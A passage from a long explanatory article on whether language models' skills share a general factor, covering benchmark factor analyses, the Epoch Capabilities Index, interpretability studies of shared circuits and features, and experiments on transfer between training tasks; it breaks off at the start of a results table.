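A single factor may not explain everything, however, even when every benchmark loads highly on it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted one factor to the scores of 3,792 language models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The loadings ran from 0.65 to nearly 1, but the one-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.304 on a standard measure of misfit where 0.08 or above counts as poor. The lowest loading belonged to TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats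 popular misconceptions. Doing well on it evidently requires something that tests of knowledge and reasoning measure less well.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 leaderboard models. They favoured a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure fitted the correlations much better than one that treated the benchmarks as fully independent. But the two predicted answers held back from the analysis almost equally well, with average errors of 0.21 and 0.22.

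The size of these leaderboard samples is also a little misleading. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A thousand variants of one model provide much less evidence about how abilities correlate than a thousand models trained separately.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer wanted to know how the pattern had changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the table is empty, since old models never took the new tests and developers stop reporting the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks:

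- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems told as short stories
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance across these 19 models. Some of that is because the earliest models do worse on every test and the latest do better, which makes any two tests correlate. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance.

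Despite this common dimension, scores on some pairs of benchmarks correlate more strongly than others. With the trend removed, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. Krakauer calls GSM8K and HumanEval an execution cluster, because both require carrying out a procedure step by step, and he calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning cluster.

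He also subtracted the first component from the original scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce roughly that average. When a component weights five tests almost equally, subtracting it makes each model's five leftovers add up to about zero. If the leftovers vary equally on every test, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The two clusters are better supported, because they also appear in the detrended scores, where nothing forces any correlation to be negative.

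Krakauer then divided the models by period. Too few had taken GPQA Diamond in every period, so this comparison uses the other four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In the last period, developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension, which separates depth of search from breadth of recall.

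The 64% comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer says he can't confirm it statistically. In his analysis of seven models on the same four benchmarks, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about once in twenty tries. With four models, chance would produce one that large more often. The figure is compatible with both no general factor and one as strong as before.

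The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on seven or eight models in each period. Krakauer considers it real because there is hardly any time trend among models released within a few months of each other. A test for a break in the series also pointed to early 2024, but he acknowledges that the groups of models it compared overlapped almost completely. Parallel analysis shows that there was a general factor in both periods, but does not show that its strength changed by more than chance would explain.

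Correlations can also fall because models' scores have moved closer together. A few lucky or unlucky questions hardly affect the ranking when a group's scores on a test run from 20 to 95, but they can reorder the group when all the scores lie between 85 and 95. By 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks, so the correlations were likely to weaken somewhat even if the structure of the models' abilities had not changed.

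### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned the common dimension into a scale. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability C to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. If a benchmark had D = 140 and a = 0.2, the expected score would be 12% for a model at 130 and 88% for a model at 150. The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's D and a together from overlapping results, so it doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable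 in their own domain.

The index, which combined 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model, predicted actual scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to examine what the index missed. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variance. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

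Most models hadn't taken most of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may make related models look more alike than they are, which is a reason to be careful with a component that separates one company's models from another's.

Epoch AI described two worlds that could produce a dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

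### A general factor without a general ability

Psychologists had the same dispute a century ago. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that Spearman's positive manifold doesn't require a general ability.

Suppose that every model has 100 narrow skills and that its level in each is independent of its level in all the others. Being good at one skill then says nothing about the rest. Each test draws on 80 of the 100 skills, picked at random, and a model's score is the sum of its levels in those 80. Two tests will have on average

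80 × 80 / 100 = 64

skills in common. If each skill varies between models with variance σ², a test score has variance 80σ² and two tests have a covariance of 64σ². Their expected correlation is

64σ² / 80σ² = 0.8

In this model, each test draws on 80 of 100 skills, and there is no general ability. Any two tests must share at least 60 skills, so their underlying correlation is at least 60/80 = 0.75. The expected correlation is 0.8, so with five such tests the first component's expected share of the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 84%, which lies between Krakauer's 77% and 90%. If each test drew on only 10 skills, the expected correlation would be just 0.1. A strong general factor can therefore come from wide overlap between tests.

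Thomson's model shows that we can't infer a single all-purpose ability from the correlations. But the tests in his model still share many skills, with each skill used in four out of five tests on average.

The same correlation can also arise when the tests have no parts in common. Suppose many companies sell the engineer's text box, with its three separate tools, and richer companies buy better versions of all three. If each tool's quality is the sum of the company's budget, with variance 4, and independent luck, with variance 1, then any two tools correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor that reflected differences in the companies' budgets.

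### What could play the part of the budget

Model size could explain why scores rise and fall together, because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined models' scores on 19 sets of difficult puzzles from a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of weights predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but a moderate correlation remains. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in their leaderboard scores to size.

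Kearns went further and argued that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. When Kearns included size as a cause of the abilities, two factors of similar importance replaced it, at 41% and 36%. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped growth. Rescaling the scores without including size produced nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling may therefore have split the dominant factor, with size adding little.

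Release date may also explain why scores rise and fall together. In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank in mathematics predicted its rank in coding almost as well as it predicted its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch cautions that some of the benchmarks cover a very long period. One includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

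Krakauer's detrending removes much of the effect of release date, but less of the effect of model size. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model at about the same time, and the large one will score above the trend line on most benchmarks. Much of the 77% that remained may therefore still reflect differences in size and spending.

Training data could have a similar effect. Developers draw on much of the same web text, and a developer that collects more of it and filters it better will end up with more good French, code and contracts. A model trained on that text can improve at all three together, even if the network stores the skills separately.

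Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. If every large company prepares its models for the same twenty tests, and some prepare more thoroughly than others, the twenty scores will correlate. Epoch thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, was better evidence for its contingent world than Claudiness was. But it said this training might generalise well to other tasks, in which case the spending would be weak evidence.

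Psychologists have proposed another cause, called mutualism, in which skills that begin separately help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then enlarges the child's vocabulary. Something similar might happen in language models if, for example, better English helped a model learn from the comments in computer code. This would be a form of transfer, in which training on one task changes performance on another. The skills could improve together even if they used different parts of the network.

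These causes can operate together, and all are compatible with a model using shared parts for different tasks. A larger model might be better at both French and code because its shared parts are better, or because it has more room for separate ones. Adjusting the scores for model size removes the evidence for both explanations.

### What scores can settle

The correlations between models' scores on different tasks rule out the simplest version of the narrow-skills view, in which each skill is separate and depends on its own causes, such as its own data and research team. If that version were true, the correlations would be close to zero.

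The clusters and Federiakin's poor fit are evidence against the opposite extreme, in which one ability determines every result. Haznitrama and colleagues found further evidence when they tested ten models that can process images on Raven's matrices, which many people would consider a standard measure of intelligence. In these puzzles, the test-taker completes a 3 × 3 grid of shapes. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. GPT-5 solved about 28% of the puzzles and Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, solved about 49%, while people average 81%.

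The common dimension helps predict a model's score on a new test if the test resembles the old ones and the model resembles those already in the table. Even then the predictions are rough. If two tests correlate at 0.8, predicting a model's score on the second from its score on the first still leaves a typical error of 60% of the spread in scores on the second, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. This matters when evaluators use general scores to judge a dangerous capability that nobody has tested directly.

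Epoch suggested testing the deep and contingent explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and isn't in any model's training data. If models' scores on it followed the general dimension, the deep explanation would gain support. Epoch acknowledged that such a test is difficult to design because outsiders don't know what a model trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. The Raven's puzzles come fairly close to such a test, but the models' poor results may reflect trouble with reading the images rather than with reasoning about them.

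Scores can't show whether a model uses the same parts for French and for code. To find out, researchers have to examine what happens inside one network, or change one of its skills and measure whether the others change too.

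## Do different skills use the same parts of the network?

Anyone with a model's weights can read every number in it, including the ones it computes while answering a question, but the numbers aren't labeled to show what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, therefore experiment on the network by switching off a component or changing its activity and checking which answers change.

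These experiments have found both shared and separate parts, sometimes in the same model. The result depends a good deal on the size of the components studied.

### Components, circuits and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it over dozens of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token's list separately. An MLP block has thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a number that depends on how well the list matches some pattern, and that number sets how much the neuron adds to the list. All these components read from and add to the same lists, so any of them can affect any later one.

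A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One way to find a circuit is ablation, setting a component's output to zero or to its average and measuring how far accuracy falls. Another is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", then repeats the first run with one component's activity copied from the second. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that component carries information the model uses to produce its answer.

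Single neurons are hard to study because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't dedicate a neuron to each one.

If each concept switches on its own pair of neurons, four neurons can represent six concepts, because they form six different pairs. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. In the four-neuron case, suppose French uses neurons 1 and 2, tax law uses 1 and 3, and Python uses 3 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to both French and tax law, which are unrelated. The scheme works while one concept is active at a time, but French and Python together switch on all four neurons, just as all six concepts would. This ambiguity is rare because any given passage involves very few of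 the concepts a model can represent.

To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network that imitates the first using features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained one to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. The training reduces

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

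where y is a block's real output, ŷ is the imitation and λ sets how strongly to discourage activity. On the order of a hundred features end up active at each token, out of as many as 30 million. The imitation is far from perfect. On a varied set of test prompts, the best version for a small 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original half the time.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a shortcut alongside this two-step route. The method gave them satisfying insight into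 only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits to answer the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, according to Willison's (2025) summary in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. If the model stored each language separately, it would need three sets of parts to do this.

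In a later experiment, changing the shared part changed the model's answer. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Representations of the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced them with representations of "long" and "longer", the model's Chinese answer changed from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The Chinese answer must therefore have depended on representations the model also uses for English.

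Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar result for grammar. They compared English and Chinese, and their evidence suggests that models use the same circuit where the two languages form sentences in the same way.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages to test whether languages share representations only because English dominates the training data and everything passes through it. Shared representations appeared even when the data contained no English or had no dominant language.

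The sharing is incomplete, however. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the fact that a model can answer a question that requires several facts when it is asked in English, but fail the same question in another language. The processing before or after the shared parts must therefore differ between languages.

Languages are also the skills most likely to share parts of the network, because a French sentence and its English translation have the same content. A stronger test would use two tasks with different content.

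### The same attention heads in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the parts of the network that GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, uses for two tasks. In the name task, the model reads text like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". In the color task, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's color.

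The two circuits work in much the same way. Some heads detect a repeated word, a middle group passes that information on, and a last group, called mover heads, copies a word from earlier in the text to the output. In the name task, the middle heads steer the mover heads away from "Tom" because it appears twice. In the color task, however, they steer the mover heads towards the color of the repeated word, "pencil".

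Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two.

Merullo and colleagues then used what they had learned from the name task to improve the model's performance on the color task, where it was right only 49.6% of the time. The heads that suppress the wrong name were also active on the color task, but their signal was unclear and didn't help. Adjusting four heads so that the circuit behaved as it does in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%. This is better evidence than the 78% overlap, because the researchers used their knowledge of one task to predict how to change performance on another.

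But both tasks consist of finding a word in the text and copying it. Other researchers had found a third circuit in GPT-2 Small, which decides whether one number is greater than another, and Merullo and colleagues note that it shares essentially no heads with the circuit for the name task. Their experiments show that a model can reuse a copying procedure for different subject matter, but not that it uses the same parts to copy and to calculate.

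### Information that many processes can use

*Verbalizable Representations* reports a broader kind of sharing in much larger models. It uses the idea of a global workspace, from a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes exchange information through a small common store. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens the workspace's contents to thoughts a person can put into words, as opposed to the way the brain adjusts posture without the person noticing.

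To look for such a store, the researchers measured how small changes in the residual stream affect what the model is disposed to say. For each layer ℓ they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the stream at the last layer, from which the model reads off its next token. The average covers 1,000 prompts, and it includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. For each word in the vocabulary, it leaves a direction in the residual stream that generally makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

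If different processes share these directions, changing one should affect every process that uses it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several prompts about France, asking for its capital, language and continent. For each prompt, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The 40% success rate at the original strength is enough to show that many processes use the same representation, but the failures suggest that a good deal of processing may not use it.

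The researchers also found tasks that don't depend on the workspace. When a model read a Spanish passage and they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, its answers to questions changed. For example, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

They then suppressed the ten most active directions at every token and ran the model on 14 tasks. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies and questions requiring two linked facts fell well below that of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. It was almost unaffected at judging the sentiment of a text, extracting an answer from a passage and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Since MMLU covers so many subjects, it's surprising that a model can do so well on it without its most widely shared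 representations.

This is good evidence that different skills share information, but it doesn't show that they share a processor. The part of the network that finds a capital and the part that finds a continent may both read "France" from the same place and have nothing else in common. Such a model would resemble the toolbox from the AlphaGo Zero debate, except that its tools would share a common format, so any tool could use another's output. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

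### Addition by rough rules

One would most expect to find a single reusable procedure in arithmetic, since column addition works for any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a procedure in four models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. They found many neurons that each apply a rough rule, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

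Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every answer in that range.

Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. For example, four neurons might respond to 347 + 285. The first two detect the sum's approximate size. One favors answers from 620 to 640, and the other favors answers from 625 to 650. The third responds when the numbers end in 7 and 5, and favors answers ending in 2. The fourth responds when both numbers are odd, and favors even answers. If each neuron adds one point to every answer it favors, the leading candidates score as follows.

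| Answer | 620–640 | 625–650 | Ends in 2 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 632 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 622 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 642 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 634 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 631 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer, 632, wins even though every rule also favors many wrong ones. No neuron carries a digit or adds a column.

The example also shows how such a system goes wrong. If the first neuron fails to respond to this particular pair, 632 and 642 tie at three points. Nikankin and colleagues found something like this when they compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The sums it got wrong also had relevant neurons, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

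In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Researchers matched 91% of these neurons to rules they had defined. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model kept much of its accuracy because neurons for other rules still contributed to the right answer.

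This is evidence against a single procedure for all arithmetic, let alone for every task, but the operations still share parts of the network. About 45% of the neurons important to each operation were unique to it, so more than half also mattered for at least one other operation. For example, a rule about odd numbers can be useful in both addition and subtraction.

The result has limits. People chose the categories of rules, and a neuron counted as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%, a loose threshold. These models also process a number such as 347 as a single token, so they don't receive the separate digits that column addition requires. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer every problem immediately, without writing out any steps.

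### Good predictions from incoherent parts

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well enough must contain a coherent account of its subject. They trained transformers only on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models produced was legal.

The researchers then tested whether the models had an underlying map. A system with a map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, and it should distinguish routes that reach different corners. The models did badly on these tests, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist. But one of two models trained on the board game Othello passed, so this kind of training can sometimes produce a coherent model of the world. The failures show that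 accurate predictions aren't enough to prove that a model has a coherent map. They don't show that large language models lack one, since the systems tested were narrow.

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished picture. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture without controlling any meaningful feature of it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits what should be one piece of information among unconnected parts, and entangled, because it mixes unrelated information. They suspect that large language models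 have the same defect, but results from networks that draw one picture can't show whether they do.

If they are right, a model might have several unconnected versions of the same skill, each of which works in some contexts. Test scores wouldn't reveal this, and a researcher who found one version might wrongly conclude that the model uses it everywhere.

### Do the experts in a mixture of experts have subjects?

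Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ is an expert's output and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it didn't pick. Developers use this design to save computation. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so a token passes through about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights.

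Training determines what each expert in a mixture-of-experts model does, so experts don't necessarily specialize in subjects such as biology or law, despite the name. Mistral's researchers found no clear division by topic in Mixtral, which sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to much the same experts. The patterns they noticed had more to do with form, such as the indentation in computer code.

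Other designs divide their work somewhat more by subject. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, has 64 smaller experts per layer, and its developers found some that were used mainly for code or scientific papers. A neat division is unlikely, partly because developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that idle experts don't waste memory. Every token also passes through the same attention heads, whichever experts it uses.

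The routing that Goldfeder and colleagues cited as a sign of specialisation shows that different tokens can use different weights, but not that different skills do, since a contract and a poem both contain commas and common verbs.

### Overlap across many tasks

Studies of one or two tasks can't show whether sharing is typical. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, Merullo's name task, a multiple-choice task about colors, and easy and hard science questions. They ranked the components by importance on each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples.

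They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap between different tasks' circuits was 0.56 when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Even addition and science questions shared many components. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit did.

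When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons, the result reversed. The overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks except the easy and hard science questions. Removing a task's own circuit now lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

The two results are compatible because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but entirely different neurons inside it. Shared heads and blocks are therefore weaker evidence of a shared method. This applies to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, but not to their repair experiment.

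Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's common circuit, so two examples of the same task relied on largely different neurons. This is roughly what we would expect if a model did arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, applying different rules to different sums. But it also means that "the neurons for addition" are a less definite set than the low overlap between tasks suggests.

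The choice of ranking method also affects the measured overlap. Li and Subramani used two methods, and the circuits they found with each for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under one of the methods. Overlap percentages from studies that use different methods therefore can't be compared directly.

Overlap in components can also overstate or understate how much computation two skills share. In the four-neuron example, switching off neuron 1 would damage both French and tax law, although they have no concept in common. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that an attention head reused by different tasks often produces different outputs for each. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that two tasks ending in a yes-or-no answer shared some components, but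 cautions that these may produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

Different skills can also follow the same steps while using different parts of the network. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six kinds of instruction in Llama models, such as requirements about a reply's format. The tasks shared few important attention heads or neurons, but the overall sequence of steps was the same.

A more informative test is whether one task's circuit can do another task's work. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) defines F(A, B) as the share of the model's behaviour on task A that the circuit for task B reproduces, and compares it with what A's own circuit achieves:

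F(A, B) / F(A, A)

If the arithmetic circuit reproduces 80% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic and the grammar circuit reproduces 20% of it, the ratio is 0.25, regardless of how many connections the circuits share.

### From small models to large ones

Much of the most detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than those in use today, but the pattern of overlap seems to persist in somewhat larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for several text-grading tasks in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Any two circuits shared about half or more of their components. These were all grading tasks, however, and even circuits for variants of a single task don't always overlap much more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66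 between the connections used for such variants.

Skills also stay separate at a finer level as models get larger. *Weight Patching* found as little overlap between skills in Llama models with 8 and 13 billion weights as in one with 3 billion, and Nikankin and colleagues got similar results for Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. Neither study found evidence that larger models replace many specialised neurons with a few general ones.

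For the workspace, there is some evidence that model size helps. In a test with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate fact, such as which animal spins webs, replacing that fact gave the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. None of these studies maps circuits across many unrelated tasks in a current frontier model.

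The kind of task may be a bigger gap than model size. Most circuit studies use short prompts with one-word answers, because these are easy to score and trace, but current models often write out long chains of reasoning before answering. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school arithmetic problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace. Any process in the network can then read those results from the text, as it reads the user's question, so skills that share no neurons can still use one another's results.

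## Does training on one task change performance on others?

Researchers test for transfer by training a model on task A and measuring its performance on task B before and after. These experiments can show whether training on A causes a change in performance on B, unlike correlations between different models' scores.

A good transfer experiment needs a control. Suppose a model scores 40 on contracts before training and 52 after training on French. An identical copy that gets the same amount of training on crossword clues scores 50. The first model gained 12 points, but only 2 of them depended on French in particular:

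transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B after equal training on something else)

The other ten points have several possible explanations. The model may have learned to put its answer where the marking software looks for it, which has little to do with contracts. Or it may have learned to work through a problem before answering, which would help with nearly everything. Many studies compare a trained model only with the same model before training, so their results don't show how much of a gain came from the chosen task.

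### Code and reasoning in text

Developers have long suspected that training language models on computer code makes them better at reasoning about other things. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining, the initial stage, in which models learn to predict text. They trained 64 models, with either 470 million or 2.8 billion weights, on different mixtures of code and ordinary text.

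In one experiment, six of the smaller models each trained on 200 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. The model with 25% code did 3.4% better than the text-only model on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, despite training on 50 billion fewer tokens of text. It did 3.4% worse on questions about world knowledge. This gap grew to 31% with 75% code and 86% with only code. The code-only model also did 18.3% worse than the text-only model at reasoning.

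The order of training mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text did 8.8% better at reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Aryabumi and colleagues' preferred recipe, which began with an even mixture of code and text, improved reasoning by 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2%.

These results suggest that facts and reasoning transfer differently. Code contains few facts about history, so it can't replace text about history. But training on code evidently improves reasoning about text. This may be because code gives models practice at keeping track of changes, which is needed to follow both a program that moves values between variables and a story in which people pass objects around. The experiments didn't test that explanation, and the models were very small by current standards.

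### Why the method of training matters

Developers often train language models further on mathematics because software can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models to find out whether this training helps in other fields. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

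Training method predicted transfer better than model size did. Huan and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
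|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning damaged several other skills, which researchers call forgetting. One plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning made the model imitate everything about the larger model's text, including habits of style irrelevant to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own answers more probable, so the model changes less. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly changed the probabilities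 of logical words such as "but" and "so", while supervised fine-tuning also changed those of many irrelevant words.

They also measured how much each method changed the model's internal activity. Reinforcement learning changed it less, but on tests that require little reasoning the difference was small, 36.9 against 38.2 for the fine-tuned model in the table. Such a small difference can't explain why one model got better at spotting invented facts while the other almost lost the ability.

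The gains from reinforcement learning also need careful interpretation. Huan and colleagues report a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on a group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. For tests that require little reasoning, the index was 29.3, but it falls to about 5 without CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. A model that solves 60% of competition problems but correctly answers only 10% of questions about a passage is probably giving its answers in the wrong format, and almost any further training might fix that.

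### A control with equal training

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide the missing control. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a second network, trained on people's preferences, scored its responses.

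| Test | Before | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
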